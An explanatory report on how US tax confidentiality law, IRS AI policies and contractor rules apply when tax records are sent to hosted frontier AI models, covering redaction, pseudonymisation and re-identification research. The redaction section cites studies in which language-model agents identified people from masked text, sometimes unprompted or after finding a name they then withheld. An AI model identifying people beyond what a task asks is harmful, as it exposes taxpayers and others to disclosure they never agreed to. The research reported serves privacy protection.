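# Data residency, privacy and data sharing between agencies when government uses hosted frontier AI models

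## What happens when a tax agency sends records to a hosted AI model

Governments have begun to use commercial artificial intelligence models that run on a company's computers. The most capable, often called frontier models, can read long documents, compare figures and draft reports. To use one, an agency sends text over a network and gets text back, so government records pass, at least briefly, through machines the government does not own. Several kinds of rules apply to this transfer. Data residency rules limit where an organisation may physically store, process or open data. Privacy and confidentiality rules limit who may see the data and for what purpose, and other rules govern when one agency may share records with another. All of these rules are harder to satisfy for tax records, which are among the most revealing and strictly protected records a government holds. The United States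 has unusually detailed rules for its tax records.

### An invented audit

Suppose an examiner at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, is auditing the owner of a small landscaping business. The return reports $412,000 in receipts, but monthly summaries from the owner's bank show $471,000 in deposits. The examiner opens an AI tool on an agency laptop, attaches the return and the bank summaries, and asks what could explain the gap and which documents to request.

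A draft audit memo comes back within a minute. According to the memo, $40,000 of the $59,000 gap came from a single transfer labelled as a loan from the owner's sister, and the examiner should ask for the loan papers. The memo also lists the deposits that make up the other $19,000. The examiner checks the figures, corrects a date and puts the memo in the case file. By then the owner's Social Security number, the sister's name and the names of a few dozen customers have left the agency's machines.

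The tool uses a hosted model, one that runs on computers controlled by a vendor or cloud provider. Software on the agency's side joins the question, the return and the bank summaries into one block of text, the prompt, then encrypts it and sends it to a data centre. A server there decrypts the prompt and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then runs the tokens through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. The model writes the memo one token at a time, each depending on the prompt and the text so far.

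Engineers call this step inference. It does not by itself change the model's weights, so the next customer uses the same model as before. The systems around the model may still store copies of the prompt in logs and temporary files.

Training sets the model's weights. The developer runs the model over enormous quantities of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. If a vendor later added the examiner's prompt to that text, details about the landscaper could shape a model that strangers use. Much of the dispute over vendors' rights is therefore about whether they may train on prompts sent for inference.

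Two further techniques, retrieval and agents, change how much data reaches the model. With retrieval, software searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. The examiner attached one return, but the tool might add last year's return and notes from an earlier audit without the examiner choosing either. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools over many steps. An agent working on the landscaper's case could query a database for the sister's return, then use the result to make another query. The examiner would still have typed only one question, but the records that reached the model would depend on the permissions the agency had given the software.

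An agency can avoid sending records outside by running a model on its own machines. Some developers publish their models' weights, and one of these models may work well for a narrow job such as reading scanned forms. An agency that wants the best model usually has to rent access, because the developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights private. The weights are their product, and anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards. The largest models also need racks of specialised chips, which cost far less per question when many customers share them.

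The Treasury Department, the parent of the IRS, also has a policy of favouring commercial products, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Officials who want anything else must justify it in writing. Treasury's chief information officer told GAO that custom models cost more and that the IRS should therefore use more commercial AI products that had already passed a federal security check. Many commercial products are hosted, but not all. About 80 percent of the IRS's AI uses already involved contractors to some degree.

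### Who can see the record

Five kinds of organisation are involved in the landscaper's case. The table lists what each can technically see. The law and the contract often allow them to do much less than that access makes possible.

| Party | Part in the case | What it can technically see |
|---|---|---|
| Tax agency | Holds the return and employs the examiner | Everything, including its own log of prompts and answers |
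| Integrator | Builds the tool that connects the agency's files to the model | The whole prompt and memo, if they pass through its software in readable form or its staff maintain the system |
| Cloud provider | Owns and runs the data centre | Encrypted traffic and files; ordinarily also readable text in the server's memory while the model works |
| Model developer | Trained the model | Everything sent, if it runs the service itself; possibly nothing, if the cloud provider runs a sealed copy of the model |
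| Other agencies | None at this stage | Nothing, until the tax agency passes on the return or the memo, or shares a system with them |

One company can appear in several rows, for example when a cloud provider offers its own model. Encryption protects the prompt on its way to the data centre and any saved copies on disk, but an ordinary model computes on readable text, so a machine somewhere in the chain has to decrypt the record. Whoever administers that machine or holds the keys could read the record unless further controls prevent it.

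### Why tax records are a special case

Unlike a customer who dislikes a shop's privacy policy, the landscaper could not go elsewhere, because the law requires people to file and punishes them for leaving things out. Tax files cover almost every adult and business in a country. Besides income, they record marriages, children, medical costs, debts, and gifts to churches and political causes claimed as deductions. They also name people who never dealt with the tax agency, like the sister.

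Tax collection also depends on trust, more for some people than others. Employers report wages and withhold tax from them, so a salaried worker who distrusts the agency can still hide very little income. A landscaper whose customers pay by cheque or in cash can hide much more. If people in that position believe that their returns may end up with a technology company or an immigration officer, some will report less or stop filing. The size of the effect is hard to measure, but it would fall on the income that tax agencies already find hardest to detect.

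Congress wrote the current US tax confidentiality law in 1976, after the Watergate investigations showed that President Nixon's White House had sought tax information about political opponents and pressed for audits of them. The law, section 6103 of the tax code, ended the president's broad power to decide who could inspect tax returns and made returns confidential unless a statute permits disclosure.

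### How much AI the IRS uses

GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, compared with 10 in August 2022. That comparison exaggerates the growth because the 2022 count missed at least 43 uses that had already begun but were not added to the agency's internal list until 2023 or later. The IRS had started 84 of the 126 since June 2022, which suggests growth closer to a tripling in three years. Of the 126, 49 were in operation and 77 were still in development.

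The IRS had marked 65 of the uses as too sensitive to publish or as research exempt from publication, which left 61, fewer than half, that the public could learn about. FedScoop, a trade outlet, reported that Treasury's next public inventory listed 61 uses for the IRS, up from 49 a year earlier. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, has asked for more openness about how officials decide what goes into the inventory.

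Other counts of the IRS's AI uses differ by date and definition. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the independent watchdog over the IRS, recorded 30 active and 38 planned projects in February 2024. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, summarised TIGTA's September 2026 report as describing hundreds of uses, some of which the IRS had not yet assessed for risk.

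None of these totals is the number of systems like the examiner's tool. Much of what the IRS counts as AI consists of predictive models that take figures from a return and produce a score, such as the likelihood that an audit would find unpaid tax. Two uses date from 2008, long before today's chatbots. GAO's description of the 43 uses for compliance and fraud mostly fits this pattern: a model produces a risk score or recommendation, and an official decides whether to open a case. An agency can train such a model on its own past audits and run it on its own servers. IRS officials worried that fewer audits would leave them too little data to retrain their existing models.

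Generative models produce text, images or code, and the agency usually gets them already trained on a vendor's data. GAO found several generative tools in use at the IRS, including some that read decades-old computer code and draft modern replacements, and a meeting summariser in Microsoft Teams. Some chatbots are also generative, but others only match a question to a prepared answer.

The published rules can allow a hosted generative model to receive tax records. The IRS's AI governance policy (IRS, 2026) limits staff to generative tools that the IRS or Treasury has approved and forbids them to enter taxpayer information into public or unauthorised systems. Staff may not use generative AI in ways that risk disclosing taxpayer data unless the use is "explicitly authorized and protected". Systems that handle such data must keep an audit trail. The policy also applies fairly directly to the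 examiner's memo, because it presumes that AI is "high-impact" when it influences which parts of a return the agency audits. High-impact AI requires testing, an impact assessment and extra human oversight, unless the responsible official records a reason for deciding otherwise.

It is much less clear which hosted generative models now receive identifiable returns, or how many returns they receive. GAO's totals group the uses by purpose and stage of development, so readers cannot work out the figure from them, and more than half of the uses are not publicly reported. Services hosted by an outside company count as IRS uses when staff rely on them for agency business, but the inventory policy deliberately exempts AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while carrying out a contract. The rules could therefore allow a case like the landscaper's audit, and the published counts do not show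 how common such cases are.

### What agencies hope to gain

The IRS has reason to want such tools because it cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. Heckman (2026) reported in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that more than 4,000 hires in 2026 had left the headcount mostly unchanged. Audit staff fell by nearly a third, according to Money (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would make up for part of the losses, according to FedScoop. Treasury's leaders also expected AI to raise collections (TIGTA, 2025).

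Some of the gains would reach taxpayers. If a model identifies fraud more accurately, the agency sends fewer examiners to honest businesses, and drafting a memo in a minute instead of an afternoon could end the landscaper's audit sooner. AI can also protect confidentiality. GAO lists among the IRS's security uses a system that monitors who opens records in a data warehouse of sensitive taxpayer information and rates the risk of each user's behaviour. The IRS also expects the code-reading tools to help it replace its oldest systems, one of which runs on a 60-year-old programming language, up to several years sooner.

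Evidence of better service is weaker. Sessions with the agency's voice bots and chatbots rose from over 5 million in the 2024 filing season to nearly 25 million in 2025, but session counts don't measure how many questions were answered. MeriTalk reported that TIGTA found no performance measures and significant inaccuracies in the data when it examined the chat tools the IRS uses in collecting overdue tax. Achieving the hoped-for savings also requires skilled staff to run the systems, and in the same cuts the agency's research and analytics unit alone lost 63 employees who had supported AI work.

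Along with the gains, there are two possible harms. The first is a wrong memo. A model can misread a deposit, invent a figure or repeat a bias in its training data, and a tired examiner may miss the error. Testing should catch some of these errors, but four of the five high-impact uses that TIGTA reviewed had no testing documents, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). The second harm is disclosure, which can happen even when the memo is correct. The landscaper can appeal a bad audit, but an appeal can't undo the release of a tax return to the wrong people.

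The size of that second danger depends on where the record goes after it leaves the examiner's laptop and whose laws apply there. It also depends on what the integrator, the cloud provider and the model developer may do with the record besides answering the question, and on who else in government may obtain the return or the memo the model wrote from it.

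## When the law lets a tax agency give records to an AI vendor

Under section 6103(a) of the US Internal Revenue Code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, no federal employee may disclose returns or return information unless the tax code itself authorises it. This ban also binds contractors who have received them, and it still applies to employees after they leave. The IRS therefore needs an exception that covers the transfer before the examiner's tool sends the landscaper's file to an outside company.

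### How much of the prompt the law protects

A return is the form the landscaper filed, with its schedules and attachments. Return information is far broader. It covers the taxpayer's identity, income, deductions and debts, and whether the IRS is examining the return. It also covers any other data that the Treasury Secretary (in practice, the IRS) receives, records, prepares or collects in connection with a return or a possible tax liability.

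Almost everything in the examiner's prompt is return information. The bank summaries qualify because the IRS received them for the audit, even though a bank produced them. The names of the sister and the customers also qualify. So does the finished memo, because the IRS prepared it, using a contractor's machine, to work out what the owner owes. Even if the examiner gave no figures and only asked how to audit this particular landscaper, the prompt would reveal that the owner is under audit, and the law protects that fact on its own.

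The definition excludes data that cannot identify a taxpayer directly or indirectly. But under the IRS's *Privacy Policy* (2026), merely masking or redacting a record does not exempt it from the law.

### The contractor exception

The IRS needs the exception in section 6103(n), which permits disclosure to "any person" to the extent necessary for processing, storing, transmitting or copying returns, for programming and repairing equipment, or for "the providing of other services", as long as the purpose is tax administration. The list does not mention AI, but a hosted model plainly processes returns, and "other services" would probably cover it anyway. Tax administration includes assessment, collection and enforcement, so the landscaper's audit qualifies. A vendor that wanted the same records to improve a product it sells to everyone would have a much weaker claim to them.

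The detailed conditions are in the Treasury Department's *Disclosure of returns and return information in connection with written contracts*, a regulation that took effect in June 2007. A disclosure counts as necessary only if the contract "cannot otherwise be reasonably, properly, or economically carried out". The test is whether the vendor could do the job without the records, not whether the IRS could have used a clerk or a smaller model on its own servers. A contract to analyse audit files easily meets this test, because no model can explain a gap between receipts and deposits without seeing the figures.

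The regulation is stricter about how much the IRS may disclose. If the contractor can do the work with part of a return, or with the taxpayer's name, address and identifying number deleted, the IRS may disclose only that much. To explain the $59,000 gap, a model needs the reported receipts, the deposits and their labels, but not the owner's Social Security number or medical deductions. The examiner attached the whole return, so on a strict reading the disclosure in the invented audit breaks this rule, even though the contract is lawful. Better software could send only the relevant schedules.

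There must also be a written contract that binds the vendor to whatever confidentiality requirements the IRS prescribes, and the IRS must have the chance to see it before anyone signs. Before receiving any records, the vendor must agree to let the IRS inspect its premises. It must also warn its employees in writing about the limits on their use of the records and the penalties for breaking them. Under the IRS's *Disclosures to Contractors* (2023), a general non-disclosure clause does not meet these conditions. According to the explanatory notes to the 2007 regulation, which Tax Notes reproduces, the exception's terms also apply to contracts made outside the ordinary federal purchasing rules, so they would cover an unusual trial agreement with an AI company. The terms of service an examiner accepts when opening a personal account with a public chatbot would almost certainly not meet these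 conditions.

The conditions apply even before the agency chooses a vendor. Bidders sometimes need to see real returns to judge the work, and the IRS allows this if the written invitation to bid contains the safeguards. IRS staff must then recover all the data as soon as the bidder finishes with it. If an AI company ran the returns through its model as a demonstration, the staff would also have to recover any copies of the prompts in its logs.

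The IRS has a separate power to disclose limited facts while investigating a case, and an examiner might think it covers a question to a chatbot. The IRS tells its offices to rely on the contractor exception when they buy services, because people who receive records under the investigative power are not subject to the same penalties and safeguards.

State tax agencies can use the contractor exception too. A state agency that gives federal tax records to an AI vendor must also review the vendor on site every three years. The Internal Revenue Code does not require these reviews for the IRS's own contracts.

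### Subcontractors and summoned records

A contractor may share the records with its own employees whose duties require them, but it needs written authorisation from the IRS to pass them to another company. Several companies often provide one AI service together. If an integrator holds the IRS contract, the cloud provider that runs the server is a subcontractor, and so is the model developer if prompts reach its systems. The IRS must authorise disclosure to each, and each subcontract must repeat the main contract's safeguards word for word. A developer that supplies a sealed copy of its model and never receives a prompt gets no return information, so it needs no authorisation.

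This chain can break unintentionally. A company that already supplies the IRS with document software might add a button that summarises files using a new supplier's model. The IRS warns its staff that AI features increasingly appear inside other products without a label. In its AI governance policy, it instructs project teams to require vendors to give notice before adding such features. If a vendor doesn't give notice, the new supplier may receive returns that the IRS has not authorised it to have.

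The exception can be narrower still, depending on where the record came from. If the landscaper handed over the bank summaries, only the rules above apply. If the IRS obtained them from the bank with a summons, a formal demand for records, a 2019 law also applies. Congress passed it after the IRS hired a private law firm to help audit Microsoft. As the IRS explains the law, a contractor may receive summoned records only if it needs them solely to give the agency expert evaluation and assistance. According to the legislative history, this limit does not apply to court reporters, translators, photocopying services and similar helpers.

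A hosted model doesn't clearly belong to either group. It analyses the deposits as an outside accountant might, but it is also a machine the agency rents, like a photocopier. The IRS could argue for either comparison, and Congress wrote the restriction with lawyers in mind. At a minimum, the examiner's tool would have to record which documents came from a summons, which a plain "attach file" button does not do.

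### If no person reads the record

The argument so far rests on the assumption that sending a prompt to a vendor is a disclosure. In the landscaper's case, a server processed the readable text for less than a minute, and perhaps no vendor employee ever looked at it. The Internal Revenue Code defines disclosure as "the making known to any person in any manner whatever" of a return or return information. Neither that definition nor the 2007 regulation addresses software that can interpret text.

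One can reasonably argue that nothing was disclosed, because disclosing a fact means making it known, and nobody learns that the landscaper borrowed $40,000 when a processor multiplies numbers. The safeguards in the regulation, such as warning employees about prison, also assume that the recipients are people. On this reading, section 6103(n) exists for the technician who sees a return while repairing a disk, or the clerk who sees one while copying it. The ban would not cover an automated process that nobody watches.

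The opposing argument is that an agency can disclose a record to a vendor even if nobody there reads it. The tax code's definition of "person" includes companies, and a company can receive a file that none of its employees has opened. The contractor exception also covers storage and transmission, which a contractor can do without reading the records. Congress would hardly have needed to authorise the storage of a sealed tape if handing it over disclosed nothing. The danger the law guards against also begins once an outsider is able to read the record. If the vendor keeps a log that its staff can open next month, the taxpayer is exposed to that danger even if nobody has looked yet.

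The second reading fits the statute better in the ordinary case, where the vendor controls a machine holding readable text. The first becomes more plausible if technical controls prevent everyone at the vendor from opening the record. For a tool with a proper contract, the choice of reading makes little difference, because the exception permits the transfer even if it is a disclosure. The choice matters most when the exception does not apply, for example because an examiner used a public chatbot or an integrator brought in a supplier without approval. Under the first reading, machine processing discloses nothing, so neither the examiner nor the integrator would have violated section 6103 just by sending the prompt.

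The IRS takes the cautious view in its own policy, though the policy's wording would not bind a court. Under the policy, sharing sensitive information with a public model that is neither IRS-approved nor inside an IRS-controlled environment "is an unauthorized disclosure", with no requirement that anyone read it. A few paragraphs later, the policy says only that sharing such data with public tools like ChatGPT "may be" an unauthorised disclosure.

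### How Sweden dealt with the same question

Swedish agencies argued about this for years, because many wanted to use American cloud services but Swedish law forbids them to reveal secret data. In 1991 the country's Supreme Court held, in a criminal case about secret information, that data is revealed once an unauthorised person has it in circumstances where one must expect that person to read it. Because the test depends on what is likely to happen, an agency whose supplier had promised not to look at the data had some basis to argue that it had not revealed it.

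eSam, a cooperation body for Swedish public agencies, narrowed that room in October 2018. Its legal experts concluded that an agency should treat secret data as revealed if it made the data technically available to a supplier that foreign law could compel to hand it over. Critics replied that a remote possibility of a foreign order is different from an expectation that someone will read the file. The cautious view had practical effects all the same. In 2021 the Swedish Tax Agency and the Enforcement Authority, which collects debts, decided against moving their staff to Microsoft Teams, partly on legal grounds.

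Parliament changed the law in two steps. Since January 2021, people who work for a private supplier have had a statutory duty of confidentiality for data that they only store or process technically for an agency. Since July 2023, an agency may hand over secret data for purely technical processing or storage unless the circumstances make that inappropriate. This settled most of the practical dispute by permitting the transfer however it is classified, much as section 6103(n) does in the United States. Agencies still have to judge each service. Keeping a backup copy is clearly technical storage, but using a model to assess a taxpayer's explanation and draft an audit memo is less clearly "purely technical processing".

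### What IRS staff may enter into an AI tool

A transfer that the statute permits can still break the IRS's internal rules. The main one is in the IRS AI governance policy of 10 February 2026, section 10.24.1 of the agency's staff manual. It prohibits entering tax information, or any of a long list of other sensitive material, in prompts to any "public, non-Treasury, or otherwise-unauthorized AI system". Anyone who breaks this rule risks discipline, up to dismissal from federal service.

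Some coverage dropped those qualifying words. Benjamin Valdez's article for Tax Notes, as summarised in TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), described a ban on entering taxpayer data into any generative AI tool. That overstates the restriction, which covers a class of systems and has an exception for "explicitly authorized and protected" processing.

The phrase "otherwise-unauthorized" suggests that the problem is the missing approval, whoever owns the server, and the policy includes hosted services among the IRS's own AI uses. The word "non-Treasury" still leaves some doubt, because it could be read to cover any commercial model on a vendor's server.

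The IRS removed most of this doubt on 9 October 2026, when it revised its general privacy policy, section 10.5.1 of the manual. Staff may now use tax information in an IRS-authorised AI tool if the tool's documentation explicitly authorises that type of data and does not prohibit it anywhere. They must also follow the privacy rules for AI, the February policy on generative AI and the tool's user agreement. If the documentation doesn't mention tax information, staff may not use it in the tool. A meeting summariser approved for general use is therefore not automatically approved for returns, and the examiner would have to check what the audit tool's documentation allows before attaching a return.

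The revision also keeps the advice to "Treat AI as another person" from the IRS's *Privacy Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2024 memo. Under that advice, an employee asks of a model what they would ask of a colleague, including whether it has authority to see the record and needs it for the task. The 2026 text adds that the employee should also ask who else can view what they submit. It lists bots and "AI workers" among IRS personnel, but holds the people who use them responsible. For the landscaper's file, the advice leads to much the same result as the regulation's limit on quantity, because a colleague helping with the deposits would not need the medical deductions.

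The 2024 memo forbade staff, without exception, to train public AI models on sensitive data. The 2026 revision loosens this by forbidding it "unless explicitly authorized to do so". The change may matter little for identifiable returns, because an internal authorisation could not override section 6103.

### The contract file and the privacy impact assessment

The October revision also sets out what IRS contracts must contain, largely repeating the IRS's *Contract Privacy Requirements* (2024). The paperwork must state why the contractor needs the data, which data elements it will receive, the legal authority for sharing them and who will receive them. It must also explain how the contractor will protect the data in storage and in transit, and what happens to it afterwards. A contract involving tax information must prohibit redisclosure and secondary use. For the examiner's tool, "audit documents"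 would be too vague to identify the data elements, and a recipient list naming only the integrator would omit the cloud provider.

Contractors' staff must sign non-disclosure agreements, complete training and pass background checks before they get access to sensitive data. A team of twelve in one office can manage this, but it is much harder for a global cloud provider with thousands of technicians. The provider therefore has a strong reason to build a service in which no technician can read prompts.

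In 2026 the IRS added a note that contractors must follow the contract's privacy and security requirements when they use AI themselves. The note covers a case that the agency's inventory of AI uses leaves out. For example, a consultant hired to study overdue tax accounts might paste some of them into an AI assistant that the IRS never asked for. The consultant may have lawful access to the accounts, but the company providing the assistant would be another recipient and would need the IRS's written authorisation, like any other subcontractor.

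Before buying or building technology that uses personal information, the IRS must also complete a privacy and civil liberties impact assessment. The assessment explains what information the system uses, why the system needs it and how the agency will protect the people concerned. The E-Government Act requires this assessment, and the IRS extends the requirement to pilots, prototypes and experiments. For an AI system, the official responsible for the tool must make sure that the team completes the assessment. The team should describe how the model reaches its results, either there or in the separate AI risk assessment, as far as it can without exposing sensitive information. A contractor that supports the project must receive and understand the privacy assessment.

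For the landscaper's audit, a useful assessment would trace the return from the laptop to the server and explain why the model needs each part of it. That would probably reveal the unnecessary Social Security number before anyone sent the first prompt. But the agency writes the assessment about its own project, and the assessment cannot authorise a disclosure that section 6103 forbids. It can also become outdated. If the tool at first read only the files an examiner attached, but a later version fetched previous years' returns by itself, the original assessment would describe a much smaller transfer than the actual one. The February policy requires teams to update a separate inventory of models and data when they add a new source. That should alert someone to the change, provided the team counts the new search feature as a new data source.

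## Removing identifiers before records are sent

Before sending a prompt to the vendor, an agency can use its own machines to remove details the model does not need, such as a Social Security number. It can also disguise the details it keeps. The more it removes, the less a leak would reveal, but the model also has less information to work with.

### What a model can do with a disguised record

The mildest step is to send fewer fields. The model can still do the whole task if someone has correctly identified which fields it needs.

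Masking goes further and replaces each name or identifying number in the remaining text with a label such as "NAME". The model can still add up the deposits and identify one transfer as a loan. But it can't determine whether the lender is also listed in the file as an employee, because every person has the same label.

Reversible codes, a technique called pseudonymisation or tokenisation, solve that problem. The agency's software replaces the sister's name with "Person 7" throughout the file, keeps the key on the agency's own servers and restores her name when the memo comes back. The model can follow Person 7 from one document to the next, so it can do nearly everything it could do with the original. Anyone else who obtains the prompt can follow Person 7 too, so codes are more useful than masks but no safer. They are less safe if the agency reuses a person's code across cases.

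Aggregation combines entries into totals. Monthly totals for the landscaper would show the gap but hide the transfer that explains most of it. Totals across thousands of landscapers protect each owner much better. A model could use them to study how receipts vary by season or region, but not to audit an individual owner.

Synthetic records describe taxpayers who don't exist. A program learns the statistical patterns in real returns and generates artificial ones that resemble them. The IRS could use these to test the examiner's tool, or to let bidders demonstrate their models without seeing real returns. Synthetic records don't help with a real case. They can also reveal a real taxpayer's information, because the program may nearly copy an unusual return, such as one that combines a very high income with a rare occupation. Methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one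 record can affect the output, reduce that risk.

An audit concerns one taxpayer's actual figures, so casework mostly depends on the first three methods, which leave those figures in place.

### Church of Scientology v. IRS

In 1987 the Supreme Court decided that deleting the names from a tax return does not bring it under the tax code's exclusion for data "in a form" that cannot identify a taxpayer.

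The Church of Scientology used the Freedom of Information Act to request IRS files that mentioned it. It argued that the IRS had to delete the identifying details from protected documents and release the rest. Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for every justice who took part, rejected this argument. He wrote in the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, that removing identification from return information "would not deprive it of protection".

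He reasoned that if deletion were enough, Congress would have had little need for its long list of protected categories. Other parts of section 6103 also treat data that doesn't identify anyone as return information. Senator Haskell, who proposed the exclusion, had spoken only of statistical studies and compilations. The appeals court, whose judgment the Supreme Court affirmed, had read the words "in a form" to require the agency to rework the data into a statistical study or similar composite product.

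A masked or coded prompt about the landscaper is therefore still return information, so the IRS needs the contractor exception and a proper contract to send it. Redaction does help the IRS meet the separate rule that it disclose no more than the contractor needs. A table of average receipts for thousands of landscapers would not be return information, as long as nobody could identify a taxpayer from it.

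A spreadsheet with one coded row per taxpayer is harder to classify. Soon after the ruling, people seeking the IRS's audit check sheets argued that edited sheets were "statistical data", and the Department of Justice replied that the argument had no foundation. On that view, coded rows would probably remain protected too. The Court did not consider synthetic records. They are arguably a composite product, except where a synthetic return nearly duplicates a real one.

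In its October 2026 privacy manual, the IRS lists redaction, pseudonymisation and synthetic data among the techniques that project teams should consider for AI, and requires teams to document the limits of whichever they choose. It warns them not to treat these techniques as a blanket "declassification", and tells them to consider the risk of re-identification before giving more people access.

### How many identifiers a redactor misses

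Suppose a program catches each identifier with probability 0.98, and a tax record contains 12 of them. If the errors are independent, the program catches all 12 with probability 0.98^12, or about 0.785. About 21,500 of every 100,000 records then keep at least one identifier, and around 19,200 of those keep exactly one.

In practice, errors cluster. A program that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears, and a badly scanned page can cause it to miss identifiers on every line. In the extreme case, the same 2 percent error rate would leave 98,000 records clean and 2,000 with all 12 identifiers intact. Fewer taxpayers would be exposed, but all of their identifiers would be sent. The agency cannot tell from the error rate alone how the errors are distributed.

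Researchers have measured both the error rate and the clustering of errors on medical notes, which, like audit files, mix standard fields with local shorthand. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service, in which human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The model with the best overall score, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught 96 percent. Simple pattern matching caught 57 percent. A purpose-built hospital system caught 76 percent, though it ran without the list of patient details it normally uses. If a system catches 96 percent of identifiers and its errors are independent, 39 percent of records with 12 identifiers would still contain at least one.

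Dates raise the average because they are easy to recognise and made up 72 percent of the identifiers. The best models caught only 50 to 78 percent of unusual identifiers, such as pager numbers. Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed, 61 were local terms such as hospital abbreviations and building names. When the researchers named these categories in the instructions, the 61 misses fell to 13. A tax agency would have to do the same for its own office codes and case numbers.

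The human annotators had overlooked many of the same local terms. The models redacted 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and when an expert checked 49 of them, all were real identifiers. After the researchers corrected the markings on the ten notes with the most disagreements, Sonnet's score on those notes under the basic instructions fell from 97 to 85 percent. An agency that tests a redactor against its own staff's markings could therefore overestimate how well it works.

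A second redactor is also less useful when it misses the same identifiers as the first. If a second program with the same 2 percent error rate failed independently of the first, only about 480 records in 100,000 would keep an identifier. But Palacios and colleagues found that their four best models shared about a fifth of their misses. If the second program also missed a fifth of the identifiers that the first missed, about 4,700 records would keep one, roughly ten times as many. Training is one cause of shared misses. *PRvL* (2025), a study of language models as redactors, reports that conventional name-recognition models work poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on.

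A redactor can also remove too much. DeepSeek V3.2 caught 98 percent of the identifiers in the medical notes but made 2,264 redactions where the annotators had marked nothing, compared with 679 for Sonnet. Some of these were correct, but many deleted ordinary clinical content. In an audit, a program that mistook "Rose Garden supplies" for a person's name would delete a business expense.

Where the redaction software runs also matters. Palacios and colleagues ran their models through Amazon's cloud, under a contract that barred keeping the notes or training on them. If the IRS did the same, a vendor would receive the complete tax return before it was redacted. Running a small program on the agency's own machines avoids this, and the program doesn't have to be a language model. In the *RedactionBench* (2026) tests, small language models tuned for redaction did worse than even smaller specialised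 programs.

### Why rare details identify people without names

Even a perfect redactor leaves the facts of the case. Suppose the landscaper's county has 60 landscaping businesses, of which five report more than $400,000 in receipts, and only one of those five borrowed $40,000 from a relative last year. Together, these facts identify the landscaper even with the name removed. A rare occupation or a tiny town narrows the candidates faster, and an exact income can be enough on its own for anyone who has seen the figure elsewhere, such as a lender or a former spouse.

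Researchers could identify people in records without names before frontier AI models existed. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to single out about 87 percent of Americans. In 2013 she matched 35 of 81 patients named in news reports to their entries in hospital data that contained no names or addresses.

An agency can measure the risk of re-identification by estimating how many people a record could plausibly describe. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which a language model extracts clues from a record and ranks possible matches in a database. It then produces a shortlist that contains the right person with a chosen level of confidence. A data holder can withhold any record whose shortlist is too short. Ontario's privacy commissioner uses a risk threshold of 0.09, about one chance in eleven.

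Making the details less precise would lengthen the list, but an audit needs many of them to be exact. The agency could multiply every amount in the prompt by the same secret number and convert the answer back. The model would still find the gap, but it could no longer apply a tax rule with a fixed dollar threshold.

Language models have made it cheap to identify people from text after direct identifiers are removed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 Hacker News forum users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts. An AI agent with web search then correctly named 226 of the users (67 percent), and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A smaller study, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*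 (Li, 2026), linked six of 24 real redacted interviews with scientists to specific published works.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether masking names stops an AI agent from identifying people. They generated interviews based on public facts about real people and chose 143 in which at least one model had already identified the person. After standard software masked the names, at least one model still identified the person in 85 percent of them. Replacing the identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75 to 34 percent, but false facts would ruin an audit. Telling the models to respect privacy cut the rate to 22 percent. In 37 percent of the cases where a model then withheld the name, its searches had already found it.

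A model may also identify someone without being asked. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models two small tables, one with identities and one without, that had one person in common. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the shared person's records in 70 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in 0 to 25 percent. An instruction to protect privacy reduced these rates to about 7 percent for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5, but the models did the task somewhat less well. An examiner's agent with access to coded returns and a business register could make the same kind of link and write the name into its memo.

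These success rates probably overstate the danger for an ordinary taxpayer, because the people in the first three studies had left a public trail that matched the text, and the landscaper's deposits are not on the web. But business owners do leave public traces. When Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 old search histories without names, it identified ten people, some by matching business searches and licences to public registers. A vendor's employee or a thief with a log of coded audit prompts could try the same approach.

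### New Zealand's hashed taxpayer lists

For ten years from 2014, New Zealand's tax agency, Inland Revenue, gave disguised taxpayer data to advertising platforms, though no AI model was involved. It uploaded lists of taxpayers to Facebook, and later to Google and LinkedIn, so that the platforms could show those people reminders about matters such as student loans and tax debts.

The browser was supposed to hash the details before each upload. A hash function turns a name or email address into a fixed-length string that nobody can practically reverse. But the same input always gives the same string, so Facebook could hash its own users' email addresses and look for matches, as the scheme required. The lists contained no tax figures, but anyone who knew that a list was for people with overdue debts would learn that everyone they could match had one.

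An outsider with a copy of the hashed list could also recover phone numbers by hashing every possible number and looking for matches. Inland Revenue's *Review and Analysis of Social Media Usage for Custom Audiences* (2024) estimates that hashing every mobile number in the country, about 5.8 million, would take six seconds. Adding secret random data before hashing (salting) would prevent this, but the platforms did not accept salted data. The review accepts that hashing does not make data anonymous, although the agency's privacy policy had described the lists as "fully anonymised". It still concludes that the hashed lists were not personal information under New Zealand's Privacy Act.

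The practice became controversial in September 2024, when the public broadcaster RNZ (2024) reported on it. Inland Revenue suspended the uploads three days later and received more than 8,000 requests from people asking whether it had shared their details. In November it stopped them for the foreseeable future. The review had found the practice legitimate, and the head of Inland Revenue, Peter Mersi, attributed the decision to public concern. He said there was no evidence that the platforms had misused the data, but RNZ pointed out that the review relied largely on the platforms' own assurances on this question.

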